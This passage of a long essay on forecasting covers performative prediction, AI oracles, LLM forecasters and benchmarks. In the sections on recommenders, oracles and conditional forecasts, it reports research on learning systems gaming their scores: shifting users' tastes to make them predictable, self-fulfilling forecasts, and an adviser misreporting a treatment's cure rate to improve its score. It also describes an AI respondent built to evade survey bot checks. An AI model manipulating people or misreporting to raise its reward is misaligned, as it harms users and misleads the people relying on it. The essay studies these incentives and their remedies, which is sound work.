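where s is how far the true probability moves for each unit of change in the forecast. If s is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast is 90%, the true probability is only 82%. The same formula accounts for the lender described earlier, whose best-scoring forecast was 83% for a group with a default rate of 77%.

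A different scoring rule can bring the best yes-or-no forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided that s has a known limit. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for yes-or-no forecasts in a particular model.

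### Recommenders and predictable tastes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly argues that a recommender system designed to maximize clicks can do better by changing what users like than by finding out what they like. For example, someone who chooses sport and cookery equally often will ignore about half of the sport videos a system suggests. If that person comes to choose sport nine times out of ten, the system can recommend only sport and be right 90% of the time.

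*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning algorithms find such strategies. In a simple task, the algorithm repeatedly forecasts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, forecasting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the first number and removes 1 from the squared error on the second.

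Ordinary training did not favor the trick, because each update compared a forecast only with the current numbers. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to use the trick had lower errors, so they were copied, and large populations often ended up using it.

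Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The simulated audience usually shrank to a single type of user. Because the researchers built users' reactions into the simulation, it shows only that a change in training can make a recommender exploit those reactions more.

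*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, proposes a way to measure such changes before a company releases a new recommender. The researchers train a model on users' past choices to predict how their tastes would develop under the new system. They then estimate how much users would have valued the same items with their original tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed if recommendations were random. A large gap suggests that the system is shifting users' tastes rather than serving them.

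The test used simulated users whose choices were less random when they had certain tastes. One recommender aimed only for the next click. Another used reinforcement learning, which rewards results over many steps, and a third did the same but lost points for changing users' tastes. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, by each set of tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes users ended up with | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
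|---|---|---|---|
| Next click only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that made their choices easier to predict. Their eventual choices had almost no value to them when judged by their original tastes. The next-click recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction but by less, so a short-sighted goal reduced the problem without removing it.

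Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that nobody has measured how much of it happens in practice. Their baseline is also debatable. Someone who discovers jazz through a good recommendation has changed in a way that random suggestions might never have produced, and the method would count that change against the recommender.

Not all simulations find that recommenders push people towards extremes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) found that a recommender polarised users who began with neutral views but did not further polarise a population that was already polarised. Adding viral content, which many users see regardless of their past choices, reduced polarisation.

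### What platforms can do to real users

Experiments with real users show that platforms can change behaviour, but not that they make tastes more predictable. In *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018), volunteers installed a browser extension that switched between four versions of the new-tab page every five days. They explored the web much less when the page recommended sites. This probably made their browsing easier to predict at the time, but they may have used the recommendations because they were convenient, without any change in their tastes.

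Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of a platform's ability to steer people:

performative power = the largest average change in users' behaviour that any action open to the platform could cause

The researcher must specify the users, the platform's actions and the behaviour to measure, such as how often searchers click on a particular site. The change in behaviour caused by any one action is then a lower limit on the platform's power. The researcher does not need to know how the algorithm works or what the company is trying to achieve.

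The lender's exaggerated forecast would score 0.228 on the old data, worse than an honest forecast's 0.21, so its whole advantage comes from changing the borrowers. Hardt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the accuracy a platform can gain by steering people is at most proportional to its performative power, so a company with no such power can do no better than learn from the data it has. In their model, personalised decisions increase this power, while two competing companies with interchangeable services have none.

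Search engines have a lot of it. For Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, volunteers used a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Consistently moving the top result down cut its clicks by as much as 66%, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. They also work through a hypothetical case of a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is in one of the top two positions. If moving it down costs an average of 0.8 × 66% of those clicks, Google can influence

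0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic.

A platform may be able to steer people only by choosing who sees whose posts. In the theoretical model in *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), this lets a platform raise or lower the number of people who join a collective action, within limits.

None of this shows that a platform has used its power to make users more predictable. To test whether a long-term recommender does so, researchers could randomly assign users to either it or a next-click recommender for several months, then give both groups the same neutral feed. If a fixed model then predicted the long-term group's choices better, that recommender would have made its users lastingly more predictable. Companies rarely let outsiders run such tests, but *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how platforms with modifiable software let independent researchers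 change how posts are ranked.

### Oracles whose scored answers nobody reads

Some researchers have proposed that advanced AI should be an oracle, a system that only answers questions and does not act on its own. An oracle's answers can still affect the world, so one that is rewarded for accuracy may gain by giving self-fulfilling answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward for it:

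reward = score if the answer stays hidden, otherwise 0

A hidden forecast can't change the outcome, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to forecast 6. When people did read it, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true when people read it. The design therefore removes the reward for influence, but makes forecasts less accurate when people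 read them.

This design can help people who ask about future dangers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that they want warnings that turn out wrong because somebody acted on them. But the design is a poor fit for a central bank, which needs to know what inflation will be after it publishes its forecast.

The design also assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring, and that the outcome can be measured even when nobody acts on the answer. If the question is whether a new drug works, someone must test the drug even when the answer is hidden. No one may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, since a system that hides one answer in a hundred needs 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored examples. The 2021 paper avoids this delay by hiding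 answers only in the oracle's internal model of the world, but the forecasts then depend on how good that model is.

### Conditional forecasts and rival forecasters

Another approach is to forecast what would happen after each possible response. Suppose a Covid wave will come unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does whenever the forecast chance of a wave exceeds 50%. Any single forecast is then wrong, because a high one prevents the wave and a low one allows it. But the pair of forecasts "a wave without distancing, no wave with it" is correct whatever the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that this approach works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditional on. It could fail if the forecast also frightened people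 into staying at home without being told to.

Conditional forecasts can reward an adviser for steering people toward the more predictable action, because only the forecast for the chosen action gets a score. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If the adviser reports this honestly, the doctor picks A, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the adviser says that A cures only 20%, the doctor picks B, and the expected score improves to 0.1875. Patients are worse off, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false because A is never used.

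Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes rewarding each of two or more forecasters only for beating the others. Switching to a more predictable treatment then gives no honest forecaster an advantage, since it improves all their scores equally. Suppose one forecaster lies about treatment A while the other honestly says 50%, and the doctor goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment. The doctor picks A, and the liar's expected score is 0.34, worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. Hudson proved that this competition leads the decision-maker to the best action, and that no other kind of scoring can do so without building in a preference for particular outcomes.

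The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a test with eight possible actions and an artificial decision-maker, competition also worked when the forecasts differed slightly, and it reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. Hudson has not tested it on real decisions. Competition would do little about errors the forecasters share, since two forecasters who are wrong in the same way get equal scores.

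Boeken and colleagues offer a solution that needs no rivals. An honest forecast gets a worse Brier score when the outcome is less certain, so they score only the gap between the forecast and the true probability. One simple way to estimate the squared gap is to multiply the forecast's errors in two independent cases that received the same forecast. This could work for thousands of similar patients, but not for a single election. The method would also give the bank forecasts of 10% and 90% the same score, so it would not favour the one that saves the bank.

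### Training that never rewards influence

The simplest defence is to train a forecaster only on events that have already happened, since no forecast can change those. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods which treat outcomes as fixed during each update lead to self-confirming forecasts, without favouring the ones that make outcomes more certain. The forecaster is no longer rewarded for influencing events, but its forecasts can still influence them. As with the depositors described earlier, the result depends on where retraining starts. If the newspaper's forecast starts at 70%, it settles at 90%, and the bank probably fails even though the training did not favour a run.

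The incentive can also return unintentionally. Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learning algorithm a choice between a larger reward now and a smaller one that would improve the next round. They set it to value only the current reward, so it should always have taken the larger one. In three of five runs, it mostly chose the smaller one. Because it tended to repeat its choices, the smaller reward often came in rounds that its previous choice had already improved, and the algorithm attributed the improvement to its current choice.

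Hudson lists further routes. A system might compare possible forecasts before answering and pick the one it expects to score best. A model trained only on historical data might also keep pursuing accuracy in situations where it can affect the outcome. It isn't known whether today's advanced models would do so, and the experiments with small, simple learners can't settle the question.

This can also happen in a more familiar way, when companies choose which model to release. Hardt and colleagues note that choosing a model through live experiments takes its effect on users into account, unlike training on old data. A company could train every version of its recommender only on past clicks, then release the one that predicts clicks best after a month of use. A version that had made its users more predictable would have an advantage, much like the learners that population-based training copied.

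The company could instead test each version on users who had spent the month with a different one. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy, regularly moving learners between copies of the environment so that any change one learner made would benefit another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

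## Whether forecasters have become more or less accurate

If AI were making the social world much harder to predict, forecasters should be doing worse against simple baselines than they used to. Records of forecasts about economies, elections and the weather go back decades. Records of forecasts about world events are shorter, and AI systems now make many of the forecasts in them.

### Economic forecasts

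The best-known American record is the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which polls economists every quarter. The bank BNP Paribas found that the survey's largest errors in forecasting growth tended to come in recessions, when economists underestimated how far output would fall. In February 2020, for example, they expected the US economy to grow at an annual rate of about 2% in the spring, but it shrank at a rate of about 30%.

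One very large miss can dominate an average. Suppose forecasters are off by 2 percentage points in 79 quarters and by 32 points in one. Their root mean squared error over those 20 years is √((79 × 2² + 32²) ÷ 80), or about 4.1 points, twice the usual miss. Any comparison of decades that includes 2020 therefore mostly measures the pandemic. The government also keeps revising its growth figures, so the size of an error depends on which version the forecast is compared with. The Philadelphia Fed's *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* points out that the survey's accuracy is harder to measure than it first looks.

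Economists lost much of their advantage over naive rules long before modern AI. D'Agostino and Whelan found this decline among both commercial forecasters and Federal Reserve staff. After 1991, the staff outperformed the commercial forecasters only on inflation over very short horizons.

Every October, the IMF forecasts the world economy's growth for the next year. The table compares the average miss of these forecasts with that of a naive rule, which assumes that next year's growth will equal the IMF's current estimate for this year. The figures are approximate because the IMF revises past growth rates.

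| Years forecast | IMF's average miss (percentage points) | Naive rule's average miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2020–2022 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All 14 years | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Over the whole period the IMF's forecasts were much more accurate than the naive rule's, but all of that advantage comes from 2020–2022. Both missed the collapse of 2020, but the IMF correctly predicted that it would not recur in 2021. In the other years the IMF did no better than the rule. Its errors were about as large after the pandemic as before, so there is no sign here that growth has become harder to forecast. However, three years of post-pandemic data would reveal only a large change, and many national surprises average out in world growth.

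Well before language models appeared, economists were also bad at predicting recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani looked at 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Private-sector forecasters had predicted only five of them by April of the year before the recession.

Inflation after the pandemic prompted the most thorough recent review of forecasting errors. Ben Bernanke, the former US central bank chair, examined the Bank of England's methods, and one of his recommendations led to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Since mid-2021, the Bank had underestimated inflation by nearly two percentage points and wage growth by almost three, according to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*.

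Simple methods also failed, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. Taylor explains in *Central reservations* that the Bank's central forecast is also conditional. It describes what would happen if things such as energy prices followed an assumed path, and it will miss if they don't.

However, better methods could have prevented part of the error. *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) attributes the error to slow reactions as well as unpredictable shocks. Forecasters can use a run of growing errors in the same direction to correct their next forecast. For example, if forecasts have been too low by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points in three successive quarters, raising the next one will probably help.

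### Elections

Polls have not become less accurate over the long run. Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien collected more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. Polls in the final week of a campaign missed a party's or candidate's vote share by about two percentage points on average, and recent errors were no larger than usual.

In 2020, US national polls were off by a little over two points in each candidate's share of the vote, the measure that Jennings and Wlezien used. That is close to the international average. The American Association for Public Opinion Research reported a larger average error of 4.5 points, the worst in 40 years, because it measured the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. An error in the gap is about double the error in each candidate's share. The polling error in 2024 was smaller.

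Polls can also seem less reliable when elections become closer, because the candidate leading in the polls will lose more often even if the polls are just as accurate. Suppose polling errors in the gap between two candidates have a standard deviation of 4 points. A candidate who leads by 8 points in the polls will win about 98% of the time, but one who leads by 1 point will win only about 60% of the time.

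Pollsters have kept their accuracy steady even though fewer people answer their questions. The response rate for telephone polls by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Better methods of adjusting the sample have probably made up for some of the lost information.

### Weather and individual lives

Weather forecasts are a useful comparison because the weather does not react to them. According to the Financial Times column *Is the world becoming more predictable?*, the best seven-day forecasts, which now use AI, are as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980. The column attributes the improvement to better sensors, more data and more computing power. Most of the improvement came before weather services adopted machine-learning models in the 2020s.

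Economists have also gained data and computing power since 1980, but their forecasts have improved much less than weather forecasts. One plausible reason is that people change their behaviour, whereas the laws of physics stay the same. But weather forecasters also have a much better theory and far more measurements, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to changes in behaviour.

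The machine-learning methods of the 2010s could predict very little about individual lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, described earlier, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes. The best predictability scores were about 0.23 for a family's material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, and only around 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. If today's AI did better on the same data, that would show that methods had improved, not that lives had become easier to predict.

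### World events and changing questions

In forecasting tournaments, participants predict well-defined events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. These tournaments became an important source of data in 2011, when a US intelligence agency began funding a large contest. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used it to identify "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% or so of participants.

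Comparing Brier scores across years is difficult because the questions change. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed how it scores them. Based on figures in that paper, the average Brier score of the market prices, where lower is better, rose from 0.056 in April 2026 to 0.077 in August. More questions had been resolved by August, so the rise may only reflect a different mix of questions, not a world that had become harder to forecast.

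The change in difficulty even lowered the scores of existing forecasts. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one set of ForecastBench questions. Their published score on market questions, where 100 is perfect, fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026. Their forecasts and their margin over the market price hadn't changed, but the formula for the published score includes the average difficulty of all the questions.

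The choice of questions can affect scores more than the choice of forecaster. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) used questions from two large prediction markets in September 2026. Market prices shortly before the events scored 0.176, more than twice the August figure for ForecastBench. *ForecastGym* left out questions priced below 10% or above 90%, whereas about half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

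### How a language-model forecaster works

A typical AI forecaster is a general language model inside a program that controls what it reads and how often it answers. The program first searches for information. In ForecastGym, a language model writes up to four search queries for each question: one for the rule and source that will settle it, one for the latest news, one for how often similar events happen, and one for what might prevent the likely outcome.

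The model then reasons about what it has read. Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses nearly the same instructions for all its own bots. Before giving a probability, the bot writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The instructions also call for extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

Finally, many systems run the process several times, or with several models, and combine the answers. Using the median limits the influence of one bad run. If five runs give 12%, 15%, 18%, 20% and 60%, the median is 18%, while the average is 25%. Cassi AI's system, which leads ForecastBench, also breaks each question into smaller ones and uses another model to examine the reasoning before producing the final forecast.

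### Keeping the answers out

A language model can seem to forecast an event when the outcome was already in its training data. The safest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as ForecastBench does. Researchers who can't wait for outcomes use past events from after the model's training data ended, but a model with internet access can still find the answer by searching.

Tao and colleagues measured how often this happens. Every two days, they saved what four search services returned for questions that were still open. After 60 of the questions were settled, they repeated some of the searches, requesting only pages published before the event. With one service, the results practically gave away the outcome for 92% of the questions. Date limits can fail because many web pages have no date, and others keep an old date after someone updates them. For example, a preview of a football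 match may later become a report with the final score.

| What Gemini 3.8 Flash read | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Results from Tavily, saved before the event | 0.224 |
| Results from Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 0.137 |
| Results from Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 0.080 |

The leaked answers made an ordinary forecaster look far better than the market, so claims of high accuracy on past events deserve little trust unless the company or researcher can show what the system read.

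### Results against the best people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. The other half of the questions come from databases of economic figures, share prices and similar data, so they favour systems that can look up many numbers.

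The human scores come from the single round in 2024, so people and AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

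Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten expert forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, its head-to-head score is

score = 100 × average of ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for it)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores since 2024 comparing bots with Pros. If the bots give 50% to something that happens and the Pros give it 60%, the score is 100 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6), or about −18.

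| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The bot team had almost caught up with the Pro team by 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them in spring ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been slightly better. Individual bots were further behind the Pros than the bot team was. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, but by summer only four did.

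AI systems also do well in contests that anyone can enter. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. It is less clear how well AI handles other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

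None of these comparisons shows whether events have become easier or harder to predict. If the bots and the Pros both became less accurate by the same amount, the score comparing them would not change.

### Results against market prices

Prediction markets are harder to beat than most individual forecasters because their prices combine many people's information. ForecastBench gives its forecasters a market price that is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than they would have by repeating that price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Others had singled out these two before the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and both beat the price when tested that way.

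Access to the market price explains much of the models' apparent skill on these questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50, and copying the price exactly would have scored about 70.9. A company preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), similarly found that leading language models added very little information to market prices in 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added much more in the one round available.

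ForecastGym hid the market price from the models. On the last forecast before each event, five models had Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market. Measured against always answering 50%, the market had a predictability of 0.30 and the models between 0.02 and 0.17. Without search results, all five models did worse than always answering 50%.

The models nearly matched the market on standard sports bets. They fell furthest behind on cultural questions, such as those about album sales and film reviews, and in several other areas. Where they trailed the market badly, missing public information accounted for almost three times as much of the gap as misreading it did. Some useful information was not in any searchable text. Every search service returned predictions that one album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week, but traders were 99% sure it would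 sell more than 50,000, and it sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues used a fairly simple program, so the specialised systems that lead the tournaments would probably have done better.

Earlier tests had similar results. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026) tested four AI agents on all 104 matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. The agents' betting returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six older models Polymarket questions without letting them search. On events after their training, the four Claude models had a predictability of 0.11 to 0.15, and newer versions did no better than the ones they replaced.

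Companies make stronger claims than these tests support. Vico Technologies claims an overall Brier score below 0.15, better than all but the best superforecasters, according to the Financial Times column. That score means little without knowing the questions, because it may only show that they were easy. The company also gave an 89% chance to a US attack on Iran by the end of March 2026, when Polymarket's price implied 63.5%, and the attack came nine days after the forecast. A single success is weak evidence, since events with a true probability of 63.5% usually happen.

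AI forecasters that seem to match the market may also get their accuracy from it. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, and it did about as well as the market. Good Judgment points out that, according to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. If traders then rely on such forecasts, prices could reflect fewer independent judgements, though researchers have not observed this.

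### Forecasters that share a model

The earlier formula for errors that do not average out also gives the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

where N is the size of the group and r is the correlation between two members' errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found a correlation of 0.70 between copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ten copies are therefore worth 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1 ÷ 0.70, which also rounds to 1.4.

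Begin and colleagues let ten copies of an AI model trade with each other in a simulated prediction market. The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Markets of 20 and 40 copies did no better.

They traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The correlation was lower between models from different developers, at about 0.40. At that level, ten forecasters are worth 2.2 independent ones.

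These numbers come from general-knowledge questions, not forecasts. The models had to choose between a true and a false answer, and many of the questions involve popular misconceptions. All the copies may have learned the same misconception, which would raise the correlation. The estimate of 1.4 therefore illustrates the problem well but doesn't measure how today's best forecasters behave.

AI models' errors are also strongly correlated when they forecast real events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

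But such a correlation exaggerates how much the models share faults. When an event surprises everyone, everyone's errors go in the same direction. Two perfect forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads always make the same error, yet neither could do any better. Some of the correlation of 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have foreseen. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' finding that the correlation between models' squared errors was 0.42 for events before 2025 and 0.62 for events after mid-2025. The models could have memorised some of the earlier outcomes, while on the later ones they gave similar, cautious forecasts.

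Averaging many bots has limits in practice. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, far worse than the ten best bots. Many of the additional bots were weaker, so this result does not show how much harm shared errors did. For comparison, the median forecast of Metaculus's human crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on Spiro's questions (lower is better), about half that of the best model, even though the models may have seen some of the answers.

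Shared models could also make human crowds less accurate if people copy the same AI. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no clear influence from AI. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. In finance, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes research in which trading in hard-to-evaluate companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. Growing reliance on the same models could explain this, but other explanations are possible.

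### AI-written answers in surveys

Language models can also damage the data that forecasters use. Many polls pay people who sign up to answer questions online, and a program can now answer in their place. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of about 43,000 checks designed to catch careless or automated answers. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

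So few responses were enough because the candidates were nearly tied. If a race is tied, 30 fake answers for one candidate in a poll of 1,500 people would create a lead of about two percentage points. That is no larger than an ordinary polling error, but like other shared errors, it would not shrink in a larger poll with the same proportion of fake answers.

Real survey participants also use AI. In a study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of the people surveyed on one popular platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. AI-written answers tend to resemble each other, so they could make public opinion look more uniform than it is. Forecasters would then be too confident about how people will behave.

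It is unclear whether AI-generated survey responses have made any published forecast worse. US election polls were closer to the result in 2024 than in 2020, and pollsters who recruit people at random by post are harder to fool with fake respondents than those who accept any volunteer. Falling response rates have done more visible damage. In October 2023 the UK's statistics office suspended its usual unemployment estimates because too few people were answering its labour force survey.

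AI forecasters have a similar weakness because they depend on what they find online. The Financial Times column describes "LLM grooming", in which powerful groups publish misleading material to influence what language models learn and output. A false story could mislead many forecasting systems at once, as the false comments did in the simulated share market.

### Whether a trend is visible

Forecast accuracy has not steadily declined as AI has spread. The largest errors in recent economic forecasts came from the pandemic and the inflation that followed it, and most of that inflation came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Trading algorithms and recommender systems are older, but IMF forecasts and election polls did not become noticeably less accurate while those systems spread. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on how predictable annual growth or election results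 are. We can infer little from it about social media trends or minute-to-minute prices, for which no comparably long record exists.

A moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. On ForecastBench's market questions, the squared errors of market prices average 0.077, with a variance of about 0.022. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that average would require nearly 6,000 resolved questions before the change and as many after it, all equally difficult, while Metaculus's spring comparison used 99 questions.

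Better tools could also hide the fact that the world has become harder to forecast. Suppose a forecaster's squared error used to average 10, of which 6 was unavoidable and 4 came from poor methods. If AI tools cut the error from poor methods to 2 while new kinds of events raise the unavoidable error to 8, the average stays at 10. The forecaster's record would look stable even though the best possible forecast had become less accurate. Xu and colleagues treat this limit on accuracy as a useful signal because it often changes when the system does. Natural disasters, for instance, alter how predictable people's movements are.

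Researchers could look for such a change by applying the fixed-method test described earlier to an AI forecaster. They would save a model that anyone can download, give it the same instructions and search method every year, and ask it new questions chosen by the same rules. Its accuracy could still decline because the search results changed or its knowledge became outdated. Comparing the saved model with an equally capable one trained on recent data would show how much of the decline came from outdated knowledge. To attribute any of the rest to AI, researchers would also need a staggered comparison between early and late adopters.

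## How well AI progress and its economic effects have been forecast

AI can also make the economy harder to forecast by developing faster or more slowly than people expect. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated its pace. A government that plans its training programmes around AI will get them wrong if the technology arrives five years early or late.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the first 38 of 172 outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

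| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong, so these are not four separate failures. But the forecasters were too optimistic about another technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

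Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gives little guidance about whose long-range forecasts to trust.

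### METR's time horizon

The trend that AI forecasters use most tracks models' time horizons and comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length means how long a skilled person needs. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes, researchers time people on many tasks, estimate how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it reaches 50%. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours, even though the model itself may take only minutes.

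In early 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The difference matters more the further ahead one looks:

growth = 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | Growth over 36 months |
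|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | 35 times |
| 3.6 months | 32 times | 1,024 times |

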